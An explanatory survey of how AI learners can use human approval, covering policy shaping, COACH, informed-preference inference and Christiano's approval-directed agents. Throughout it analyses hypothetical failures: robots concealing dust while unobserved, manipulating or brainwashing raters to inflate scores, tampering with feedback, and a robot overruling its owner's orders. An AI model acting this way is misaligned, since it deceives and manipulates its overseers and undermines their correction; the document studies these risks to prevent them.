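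The learner can also have a programmed reward. It then multiplies the probability it would give each action from its own experience by the probability from the teacher's comments, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a robot's own experience would lead it to turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and its owner has disapproved of left once and approved of right once, with $C$ at 0.8. Left gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and right gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After rescaling, the robot will turn right 63% of the time.

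Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher, and Cederborg and colleagues later tried it with 26 people, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and judged the moves. They set $C$ at 0.7 and compared the human judgements with those of a program that judged moves by one strategy that always wins. Over 1,000 games on one board, learners averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the program and 462 with the people. On a harder board the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

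The researchers had expected the program to teach better than people. It did worse because it disapproved of any move that differed from its own plan, even when the move was part of another winning plan. People recognised several good ways to play. A separate problem is how a learner should set $C$ when it doesn't know how reliable its teacher is, or when that reliability varies between actions.

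### What silence means

The 26 Pac-Man teachers said nothing about 30% of the moves they saw. In the basic version of policy shaping, silence leaves the count unchanged. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this wastes information. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, the dog can take silence as a sign that it behaved well.

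Their model breaks the teacher's response into two steps. The teacher first judges whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. If they judge it right, they stay silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praise it. If they judge it wrong, they stay silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punish it. The chance of silence is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^- \ \text{ after a right action,} \qquad \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^- \ \text{ after a wrong one.}$$

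The table shows what a learner should conclude from one silence if it began with even odds and the teacher misjudges 5% of actions.

| Teacher's habit | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
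| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |

All these habits occur, though not equally often. In two studies, volunteers, many of them dog trainers, taught a virtual dog to chase away rats. They mostly praised in 125 sessions, commented on both right and wrong actions in 93, and mostly punished in only 6. Online workers given the same task were much more likely to comment on everything.

A learner has to judge correctly whether its teacher mostly praises or mostly punishes. Loftin and colleagues simulated a learner that had to choose among 192 possible policies, with a teacher who mostly praised. The learner identified the correct policy after about 65 steps if it knew the teacher's habit, and after about 153 if it ignored silence. If it assumed that the teacher mostly punished, it failed in most runs, because it took each silence after a mistake as approval.

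A learner can usually discover the teacher's habit. Once explicit praise and punishment have shown which action is right in some situations, the learner can check whether the teacher's silence there tended to follow right or wrong actions, and interpret silence elsewhere the same way. In the simulation this took about 69 steps, almost as few as when the learner knew the habit in advance. With human volunteers, a learner that inferred the habit reached a perfect policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that ignored silence.

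The model assumes that a teacher's habits don't change, but sometimes they do. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only occasional ones as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Cobot's most enthusiastic user also gave less feedback as the program improved. In both cases, a lack of feedback had begun to mean something closer to "carry on".

### COACH and the learner's current policy

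People may also change what they praise as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw their dog behave in one of these ways twice. Then every dog took the first step of the roundabout route, and participants rated that step from −50 to 50.

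People who had been watching a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, while those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good one gave it −10.8. They praised the same step in the same place when it was an improvement, and criticised it when it was a failure to improve or a lapse. Policy shaping and Loftin's method both assume that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's earlier behaviour in this way. They would keep counting early praise for the roundabout route in its favour long after the teacher wanted something better.

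MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is how well things will go, by the teacher's standards, if the learner takes action $a$ now and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is how well things will go if it follows $\pi$ for the current action too. Say the teacher values the route through the forbidden tiles at 0, the roundabout route at 6 and the best route at 10. The roundabout route then has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that always takes the worst route, 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that always takes the best route, and 6 − 6 = 0 for a dog that already always takes the roundabout route. The last result would explain why teachers stop praising what a learner does reliably. The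 experiment doesn't match the formula perfectly, since people who had watched an alright dog criticised it for carrying on as before, where the formula predicts neither praise nor criticism.

The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes an action more probable after a positive signal and less probable after a negative one, without trying to predict approval. Silence changes nothing. If teachers do report the advantage, repeated small adjustments lead to a policy that no small change can improve by the teacher's standards. The learner can therefore benefit from the teacher's foresight without planning ahead to collect praise.

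MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. The trainer then gave a single strong reward, which COACH credited to a long run of earlier actions. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

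TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted approval, learned only the three simpler behaviours. Praise could also make it unlearn an action. The researchers gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. That single reward was lower than TAMER predicted, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for moving, and it drove off. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the algorithm, so the trial doesn't show how well COACH would work for an ordinary owner.

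### When the comment is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a comment can be mistaken, though the methods do allow for slips. Loftin and colleagues estimate that their volunteers gave the wrong signal about 8.5% of the time and their online workers about 3.4%, and some participants said they had mixed up the buttons. Such slips tend to cancel out as more comments come in.

Errors caused by a false belief don't cancel out over repeated judgements. Policy shaping treats each judgement as independent evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. An owner might approve ten times of a floor that looks clean because the dust is under the rug. If $C$ is 0.8, the robot will then put the odds that it acted correctly at more than a million to one, although the owner has only given it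 the same piece of evidence ten times. COACH has the same weakness, since each press makes hiding the dust more probable.

Mistaken disapproval can do even more harm in the version that Cederborg and colleagues used. An action has a 0.5 probability of being good until someone comments on it. Approval can raise this to at most 1, which doubles the action's weight, but disapproval can bring it close to 0. An owner might not realise that a burnt pan has to soak, and press "bad" ten times when the robot leaves it in water. The robot would then be about half a million times less likely to soak the pan than if the owner had said nothing.

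A person may also approve of an action for a reason other than the learner's. Suppose a robot moves a vase away from the edge of a table to wipe underneath, and the owner presses "good" because the cat was about to knock it over. The approval is correct, but the robot can't infer from it whether the cat, the vase or the wiping mattered. If it records only that moving the vase was right in that exact situation, it has learned almost nothing it can use in the next room. To generalise, it has to guess the reason. Ho and colleagues compare this to laboratory animals that learn a useless movement because they happened to make it just before food arrived.

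In their experiments with live learners, one of the dogs that treated signals as evidence wrongly assumed that its teachers liked or disliked particular tiles. It took praise for walking along the path to mean that the path was a good place to be, and was slower to learn to enter the house than the dog that assumed nothing about its teachers' reasons. It eventually learned because its teachers' later signals contradicted the assumption.

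Pac-Man also has a score, and on the boards Cederborg and colleagues used, the learner eventually found the best way to play whether or not its teachers were right. A household robot that learns only from its owner's approval button has no score to help it correct for a mistake the owner keeps making.

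## The view that approval is evidence of what an informed teacher would want

On this view, a learner should infer from each approval what the teacher wanted, what they believed and what led them to approve. It should then do what the teacher would want if they knew the relevant facts. For example, if an owner praises a robot for a clean floor without seeing the dust under the rug, the praise is good evidence that the owner likes clean floors but no evidence that they like dust under rugs.

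Thomas Cederborg and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer stated this view formally in 2014, in *A social learning formalism for learners*. Their article defines a problem and sketches ways to solve it, but reports no experiments. They begin with a situation simple enough to solve exactly, then drop one simplification at a time.

| Step | Simplification dropped |
|---|---|
| 1 | None yet: the learner lacks only the teacher's goal |
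| 2 | The learner knows how the teacher's wishes produce signals |
| 3 | The learner works from a fixed record of past lessons |
| 4 | The teacher sees everything |
| 5 | The learner sees everything |
| 6 | The learner knows how common each way of teaching is |
| 7 | The teacher has an exact numerical goal |

### A hidden goal and a habit of signalling

In step one, the teacher has a utility function, $u^*$, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the teacher wants it, counting all its consequences. The learner cannot see $u^*$, but starts with a probability for each candidate utility function. It also knows the rule, $\Omega$ (omega), that the teacher uses to turn wishes into signals. One example is "demonstrate the task correctly 80% of the time and otherwise act at random". Another is "give a score equal to the value of this action minus the average value of the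 last six".

When a signal $f$ arrives after action $a$ in situation $s$, the learner updates the probability of each candidate $u$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(u \mid f) = P(u) \times \frac{P(f \mid s, a, h, u)}{P(f \mid s, a, h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history of earlier lessons. The fraction compares how well this candidate predicted the signal with the average across candidates, so those that predicted it better than average gain probability. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Its success depends only on $u^*$, not on the number of approvals.

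Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built working learners of roughly this kind. They first had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player, who alone could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages between rounds. The researchers then replaced the first player with programs. When a program received "good job", it credited the praise to every feature of the shapes it had just collected, and looked for the preferences that best explained all the messages so far.

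A program that has collected pink squares and blue circles can't tell from one "good job" which of them the teacher liked. If it collects only blue circles in the next round and the teacher complains, it can infer that the teacher liked the pink squares. A learner that only records which action was right in which situation can't make this inference. The best program performed almost as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

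In step two, the learner no longer knows the rule behind the signals. It has to consider pairs, each made of a possible goal and a possible way of signalling:

$$P(u, \Omega \mid f) \propto P(u)\,P(\Omega)\,P(f \mid s, a, h, u, \Omega)$$

The probability of a goal is then the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. The probability of a way of signalling is calculated in the same way.

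Suppose that either action A or action B is right, with a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher is equally likely to be an evaluator, who approves of right actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, or an encourager, who approves of any action 90% of the time. Encouragers are realistic, since some of the people who taught the simulated cook Sophie praised her to keep her spirits up. The learner tries A and then B, and the teacher approves both times.

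| Right action and kind of teacher | At the start | After approval of A | After approval of B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, evaluator | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| A, encourager | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| B, evaluator | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B, encourager | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The first approval raises the probability that A is right from 0.5 to 0.64. The second, of B, returns it to 0.5 and makes it 0.9 likely that the teacher is an encourager. The learner knows no more about the task than before, but it has learned that this teacher's approval means very little. A learner that maximised approval would have counted two successes. If the teacher had instead disapproved of B, the probability that A is right would have risen to 0.9.

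The example also shows how little a learner gains by repeating an action that the teacher has already praised. No number of further approvals could raise the probability that A is right above two thirds, because an encourager would have given them anyway. After ten more approvals, a learner using policy shaping would be almost certain that A was right.

All this assumes that only one action is right. If both could be right, as in Pac-Man, two approvals would also fit an evaluator, and no amount of practice on A and B would settle the matter. Cederborg and Oudeyer acknowledge that when two pairs predict the same signals, the learner can only rely on how probable each was at the start. But it could try something plainly wrong, such as putting the wet cloth in the cutlery drawer, and see whether the teacher approves of that too.

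### Learning to read one signal from another

A learner that knows the task can use that knowledge to work out what the signals mean. Suppose the owner demonstrates A, and the robot trusts the demonstration but tries B anyway and watches the button. If the owner disapproves, the probability that they are an evaluator rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if they approve, the probability that they are an encourager rises to 0.9.

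The robot can use this knowledge in the next task, where it has to choose between C and D without a demonstration. One approval of C raises C's probability from 0.5 to 0.83 if the owner is probably an evaluator, but only to 0.52 if the owner is probably an encourager.

The demonstrations don't have to be perfect, because Cederborg and Oudeyer only require the learner to start with some source that it interprets reasonably well in some situations. After learning a simple task from that source, the learner can search its records for patterns in the other sources, such as a frown that tends to follow failures. It can then use the frown to help it learn a new task, and perhaps discover from that task that the teacher usually looks at whichever object matters. A learner that understands the button can also use it to work out which demonstrations failed and avoid copying, for example, a basketball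 player's missed shots.

A learner that misreads the button could form a wrong idea of the task, which would then seem to confirm the misreading. Cederborg and Oudeyer compare the problem to identifying hidden objects from descriptions in several languages, none of which the reader knows well. This is possible with enough overlapping descriptions. They cite a 2011 program that began with a partial vocabulary and learned a task while working out what its teacher meant by phrases such as "go left" and "bad robot". Later programs did something similar with recordings of a teacher's brain activity.

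In step three, the learner can choose actions that will reveal how the teacher scores. Repeating an action helps when the learner is unsure what the teacher compares it with. Suppose a robot's last six attempts at sweeping were each worth 2 to its owner, and it then finds a method worth 5 and keeps using it. An owner who scores each attempt on its merits gives 5 every time. An owner who scores improvement over the average of the last six attempts gives 3, then 2.5, then 2, and after a few more repeats gives 0. If the owners score consistently, the first two scores are enough to tell them apart. A learner that mistook the falling scores for a decline in the method's value would abandon a good method.

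Repeating an action would not expose an encourager, who approves of it as often as an evaluator does when the action is right. Ideally the learner would calculate which action it expects to improve its final policy most, but the sum over all possible goals, habits and responses is too large to compute in any realistic case. A learner that approximates this by only looking for surprises might stare for ever at a television showing static, and one that tries to identify the teacher's goal as exactly as possible may waste time on distinctions that don't affect what it should do.

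### The dust under the rug

In step four, the teacher no longer sees everything. The owner presses the button according to what they believe about the world, so the learner needs a model of how the owner forms those beliefs. It might base this model on a camera image showing where the owner is looking, because it can't tell from the labels alone how closely they looked. The learner also has to allow for owners who want the place to look tidy before guests arrive, rather than wanting the dust gone.

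Suppose the robot thinks these two wishes equally likely. If it sweeps the dust under the rug while the owner is out, and the owner returns and presses "good", the robot learns nothing about which wish the owner has, because both kinds of owner would approve of what they see. If the owner watches the sweeping and judges correctly 90% of the time, "good" makes it 90% likely that the owner cares only about appearances, and "bad" makes it 90% likely that the owner wants the dust gone.

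Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore conclude that the robot should wait until its owner is watching before it sweeps dust under the rug. A robot that maximises approval has an incentive to wait until the owner looks away. By the same reasoning, a robot that may have broken something should draw the owner's attention to the damage, because learning whether it made a mistake takes priority over avoiding a "bad".

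In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out what such a learner can infer. They start from a simulated robot hand that its trainers wanted to grasp a ball. The trainers watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. A learner that knows what the trainers believed can attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

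In this theory, a person cares about certain features of an outcome and gives each a value. The outcome's true worth is the total value of its features, and the person's feedback is the total value of the features they believe are present. Say the owner values a clean-looking floor at 5 and dust under the rug at −8. If the rug always stays down, they give 5 whether the dust is in the bin or under the rug, so the robot can't learn from this feedback how they value hidden dust. If the robot once lifts the rug and shows them the dust, they give 5 − 8 = −3, and the robot can subtract the 5 to find the −8.

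Lang and Forré prove more generally that the uncertainty disappears if the person's beliefs vary enough between occasions for the learner to separate the value of every feature that matters. Their proof assumes that the learner knows exactly which features the person thinks in and what the person believes each time. They admit that nobody can write down an exact model of these for a real person, but prove that a richer model can replace it if it can represent everything the exact model can. They suggest building the richer model from a large pre-trained AI model, but have not tested this.

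Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest a way for a learner to find out when a teacher's view is poor. If 90% of the owner's judgements are correct, and the other 10% are wrong because something blocked their view, the robot may be able to learn the task despite the errors. It can then look back, see that the errors came when the sofa was in the way, and give less weight in future tasks to judgements made when the owner's view is blocked. This won't help with a mistake the owner makes every time, such as never looking under the rug, because the robot has no correct judgements to compare it with.

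### What counts as informed

The remaining steps make the setting more realistic. In step five the learner also has a limited view. For example, a robot and its teacher might be on opposite sides of a table of coloured buttons, where each can see only some of them. If the teacher judges the same action differently on two occasions, they may be reacting to a button the robot can't see. In step six the learner has no reliable figures for how common evaluators and encouragers are, so it starts with a guess, which it can improve if it has records from many teachers.

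Step seven drops the idea that the teacher has a utility function in their head. This changes nothing for the learner, which never saw $u^*$. Maximising approval now amounts to adopting one hypothesis about the teacher, namely that they know everything relevant, judge each action on its merits and never tire of pressing the button. A learner could adopt that hypothesis only where it fits.

Without $u^*$, Cederborg and Oudeyer define success by the teacher's informed preferences instead. They imagine giving the teacher every fact and concept the teacher would consider relevant to the learner's choice. The right action is the one this informed teacher would think best for the real, uninformed teacher.

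The main example is a security robot. Steve expects a man called Bill to break into his building, and has bought an expensive robot to film him for the police. A masked man, clearly much taller than Bill, drives a truck through the door. He would steal the robot if he saw it. The robot hides, sets off the alarm and sends video to Steve, who presses "bad" as hard as he can and orders it to move forward and film Bill's face. If Steve knew what the robot knows, he would presumably want it to stay hidden, so that is what it should do.

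The last part of the definition, about the real teacher, matters if the robot is recording nothing and Steve will never find out who the burglar was unless the robot moves. It might then be worth losing the robot to let him know. An informed Steve already knows that the burglar isn't Bill, so he would gain nothing himself, but he could see that the real Steve needs to be told.

One objection is that someone has to decide what counts as informed. The formal definition leaves this to the teacher, since a fact is relevant only if the teacher would think so once they knew it. This keeps the designer's opinions out. For example, if an owner would not care how much electricity the cleaning used, even after hearing about it, the electricity is irrelevant. But what a person finds relevant can depend on what else they know. Steve might care about overcrowded prisons only after he understood why he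 wanted revenge, and the definition does not specify whether to use his judgment from before or after that.

Information might also change what the teacher values. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that Steve might give up on revenge if he understood enough about how his own mind works, and the robot would then be wrong to collect evidence against Bill. They argue that a robot can't test most such possibilities and can invent one in favour of any action, just as it can imagine that crushing a butterfly would save Steve from a car accident the next day. The robot should therefore act on the few it can test. This is sensible advice for a robot, but it doesn't settle whether a Steve with different values should have authority over the Steve who bought the robot.

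Letting a learner overrule its teacher is also dangerous. A robot that can attribute criticism to ignorance can dismiss any criticism, including criticism that would have corrected it. If it has misjudged the burglar's height, Steve's order was right and the robot is ignoring its best evidence. If there is time, it would do better to tell Steve that the man looks too tall to be Bill and let him decide. Steve's approval would then be closer to informed approval, and the robot would rely less on its own guess about his mind.

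Success is also hard to measure. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that from step seven onwards no number is guaranteed to represent it, and that even perfect feedback can't establish for certain what a robot's owner would think if they knew more. They argue that a simple measure only hides the difficulty. For example, a robot built to minimise dust could get a perfect score by burning the building down. In the earlier steps, researchers can simulate a teacher with a known $u^*$ and check the learner against it. With real people, they can choose tasks where success is easy to see and show the teacher afterwards what happened, but the teacher will still not be fully informed.

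### Reward-rational choice and assistance games

Cederborg and Oudeyer leave the rule $\Omega$ almost completely open. Other researchers make inference easier by assuming more about how people behave. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody mentions. If someone switches a robot off when they could have let it continue, the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do, and avoid the same situation in future. Shoes arranged neatly by the door are evidence too, since somebody could have left them in a heap.

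To apply the method, a designer has to specify the options and say which robot behaviour each one stands for. The person then picks option $c$ with a probability that grows with the reward of the behaviour $\psi(c)$ it stands for:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. When there are two outputs and $\beta$ is 1, the model is the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF.

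Jeon and colleagues assume that praise stands for what the robot did and punishment for what the person had expected it to do. For example, the virtual dog's roundabout route is worth 6 to its teacher. With $\beta$ at 1, a teacher who expected the best route, worth 10, praises the roundabout one only 2% of the time, while a teacher who expected the dog to walk through the flower beds, worth 0, praises it more than 99% of the time. This fits the finding that people praised or criticised the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before.

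The formula doesn't naturally describe the encourager, who gives praise 90% of the time. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives praise only half the time, and the nearest alternative is to model the encourager as a teacher who always expected something far worse. In general, if the designer is wrong about which options a person had in mind, the robot draws the wrong conclusion from the person's choice.

An assistance game also has a hidden goal, but the person and the machine act together. They share a reward function, which the machine is uncertain about at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes such a game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without knowing what it will be. The assistant learns by watching its partner and has to decide when it knows enough to start placing blocks. Cederborg and Oudeyer postpone that decision, because only the final policy matters in their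 first three steps.

Assistance games also depend on a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a machine should infer from one action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. For example, a partner who places a block to the left may be starting a wall or have run out of room on the right. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant that decides when to ask its user a question, and tests it on simulated users who differ from its internal model of them, because real users would too. In the usual assistance game the person knows the goal, but informed preferences also cover a person who is mistaken about what they want.

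### When the model of the teacher is wrong

The approach depends on a model of the teacher, which is always wrong to some extent. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Most of the research concerns demonstrations, where a learner watches someone act and infers the reward that person was pursuing.

A mistake about how random someone's behaviour is can be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a demonstrator is more or less random than the learner assumes, the inferred reward is the true one multiplied by a constant, so the order of preferences stays the same.

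Mistaking the kind of bias is worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a large one further away. A learner that assumes the person is roughly rational concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more than the small one. In the paper's simulations, assuming rationality harmed the learner's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer if the learner knew about them.

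Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the person is good enough, and first proved that it might not be. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but leads it to infer a badly wrong reward. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that appear in the demonstrations, so a real person would match it only by an extraordinary coincidence.

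They then proved a more encouraging result under an extra condition. Roughly, raising the reward for something must never make a person who already prefers it switch to something else. If a higher reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover choose vanilla, then

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of the person}$$

where the constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Under this condition, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The condition is plausible but not universal, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

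They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily, with no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large one in the reward. However, even a small error in the reward can lead to very bad behaviour in some environments.

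The model also assumed that these people played with a fixed level of skill. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most work on inferring rewards assumes that the person's way of acting never changes, although people improve with practice. Teachers change too, for example by praising a dog less often once it behaves well.

With an approval button, a wrong model of the teacher can also affect which evidence the learner collects. Suppose a learner is certain that its teacher is an evaluator, but the teacher is an encourager. The learner tries A first, the teacher approves, and it keeps choosing A because A looks better. After ten attempts, with nine approvals and one disapproval, it puts the odds that A is right at 43 million to one, although the true odds are even. If it had allowed a 5% chance that the teacher was an encourager, the same ten signals would have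 left the odds at about 20 to 1, and it would have had more reason to try B.

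## The view that each action should be chosen for the approval it would get on reflection

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, proposed another way to use approval in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he calls the teacher Hugh and the learner Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

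$$a = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's rating of } a \text{ after long consideration}\big]$$

Unlike TAMER's trainers, Hugh usually doesn't press a button, because his rating is hypothetical. A robot about to sweep dust under the rug has to predict what Hugh would think of that action if he considered it carefully, not how he would react to a floor that looks clean.

A forum note, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. The program's long-term goal is to win. Its neural network proposes a next move before any search, but a long search through possible continuations may lead the program to choose a different one. Approval on reflection is like that second choice, since it concerns only the next action but comes from a lot of thought.

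### Why Arthur has no reason to arrange later approval

Arthur compares the ratings of the actions it could take now and doesn't count ratings it might receive later. It therefore gains nothing by making a mess to win praise for cleaning it up, and Hugh would give making the mess a low rating.

Arthur can still prepare for the future, because Hugh considers consequences when he rates each action. If Hugh wants a cake tomorrow, he will approve of buying flour today. Arthur buys the flour because Hugh would approve of buying it, not to earn praise for the cake later. Any long plan Arthur carries out this way therefore consists of steps that make sense to Hugh.

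A learner that looks only one step ahead can still go wrong if its action can change the person who rates it. Suppose a robot can either wipe the table or pour Hugh a large glass of wine. Hugh would rate wiping at 0.7 and pouring at 0.6, but the wine would make him so cheerful that he would add 0.2 to every rating. A robot that compares the scores it would receive after each action expects 0.7 for wiping and 0.8 for pouring, so it pours the wine.

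Arthur instead compares how Hugh would rate both actions in the same state. When sober, Hugh would rate wiping the table 0.7 and the other action 0.6. When cheerful, he would rate them 0.9 and 0.8, so Arthur wipes the table in either case. This requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur doesn't take, as well as the one it does.

The comparison is less reliable if an action would reverse Hugh's preferences. Say Arthur could show him a message that would brainwash him. The normal Hugh would rate showing it at 0 and leaving him alone at 0.9, while the brainwashed Hugh would rate them at 1 and 0. If Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards, it has to predict which Hugh will be rating. Let $q$ be Arthur's own estimate of the probability that it will show the message. Leaving Hugh alone then has an expected rating of $0.9(1-q)$, and showing the message has an expected rating of $q$.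 Arthur shows the message if $q$ is above about 0.47, so it can misbehave because it expects to.

Christiano protects against this mainly by defining the rating as the one Hugh would give if the action had not happened, and by making each action too small to contain a whole scheme for taking control. The first protection is harder to build than to state, because if the learner trains on real ratings, someone has to look at its proposals. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano acknowledges that training could produce proposals that distort a person's judgement just by being seen. Some researchers think this flaw is fatal.

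### How Hugh should rate

Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Arthur believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01. So Arthur drives across, even though a 1% chance of death is a terrible risk to take to save a few minutes.

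Hugh could avoid this by giving a high rating only to a crossing that Arthur knows is safe. He could also make the ratings reflect how much is at stake. Suppose he gives 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses, 1 for crossing one that holds, and 0.995 for staying put when crossing would have been safe. Staying put now has an expected rating slightly above 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur waits.

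Christiano expects mistakes in such a system to be fairly mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, he gets a half-hearted assistant, whereas a learner with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it skilfully and hide the problem. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he adds that a learner could predict that its user would not approve of being killed with only a very vague understanding of people. Likewise, if Hugh would want Arthur to obey an order to switch off, Arthur obeys, even if it believes it could serve him better by carrying on.

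This is convincing for obviously terrible actions, but less so for the dust under the rug, because a Hugh who rates superficially might approve of an action that conceals the mistake. Christiano acknowledges this exception.

### Objections and Christiano's replies

An approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the winning moves. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions are limited by both Arthur's ability and Hugh's. But this Hugh is hypothetical, so he can have far more time than the real Hugh, as well as powerful computers, assistants and hindsight.

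Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play the chess program should explore next, instead of choosing the move itself. If the program makes billions of these decisions a second, and Hugh would endorse each one after careful thought, its overall play can be much better than his.

Christiano's most ambitious reply is to improve the teacher and the learner together. Hugh trains a modest assistant, uses it to help him judge a more capable one, and repeats the process. This idea grew into a research programme called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). The forum post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates approval-directed agents from IDA, since a reader can find such agents attractive and still doubt that IDA's algorithms would work well enough to build them.

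A clever learner might also know something that Hugh does not. Christiano replies that Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows, and gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. If Hugh has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long, he will approve of choosing A, the best choice Arthur could make with that evidence, without having to find out where the diamond is.

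This is a lower standard than the informed preferences of the previous section, which can depend on facts that neither the teacher nor the learner knows. It still fails if Arthur has seen the diamond go into box B and Hugh has not, because Arthur will correctly predict that Hugh favours A and so choose the wrong box. Hugh therefore needs a way to learn what Arthur knows. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help, but considers it an open question whether they could explain everything a capable system understands.

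Another objection is that goals are easier to learn than approvals, because there is plenty of information about what causes what and what people are trying to achieve, but ratings of a machine's decisions are scarce. Christiano answers that a learner can use that information to predict the ratings. For example, someone who had to please an alien could watch what aliens do, infer what they want, and help them get it. A few ratings would be enough to confirm that the alien approves of being helped.

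Inferring the teacher's wishes then becomes one way to predict approval, and Arthur can abandon it where it fails. If acting on its best estimate of Hugh's goals would mean doing something Hugh would obviously object to, Arthur goes by the predicted objection. Some approvals are also easy to learn directly. Christiano once wrote a function that had to choose between two methods of calculation. He notes that he could have labelled some examples with his own choices and trained a model to predict them.

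The objection that worries Christiano most is about how Arthur makes its predictions. To predict Hugh well, Arthur might contain a process that pursues accurate prediction as a goal, or one that searches for actions Hugh would mistakenly rate highly. Christiano's answer is to apply the rule inside Arthur as well, so that it performs each calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots. At some level Arthur has to follow ordinary program instructions instead of the rule, as any system would.

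Nobody knows whether a capable learner can choose every step this way, including the internal ones. The usual training methods adjust a neural network's internal workings to improve its output, without anyone judging the steps in between. Christiano said this open question was probably the most important one for later research.

Long reflection could also lead Hugh to care less about the real world, or to decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano suggests asking instead what Hugh would think after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict and less likely to produce strange results.

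### Decoupled approval

A learner that trains on real ratings can interfere with them as they arrive. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train the learner without rewarding this interference. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It executes one and asks the teacher to judge the other. The teacher's answer changes only the probability of the judged action.

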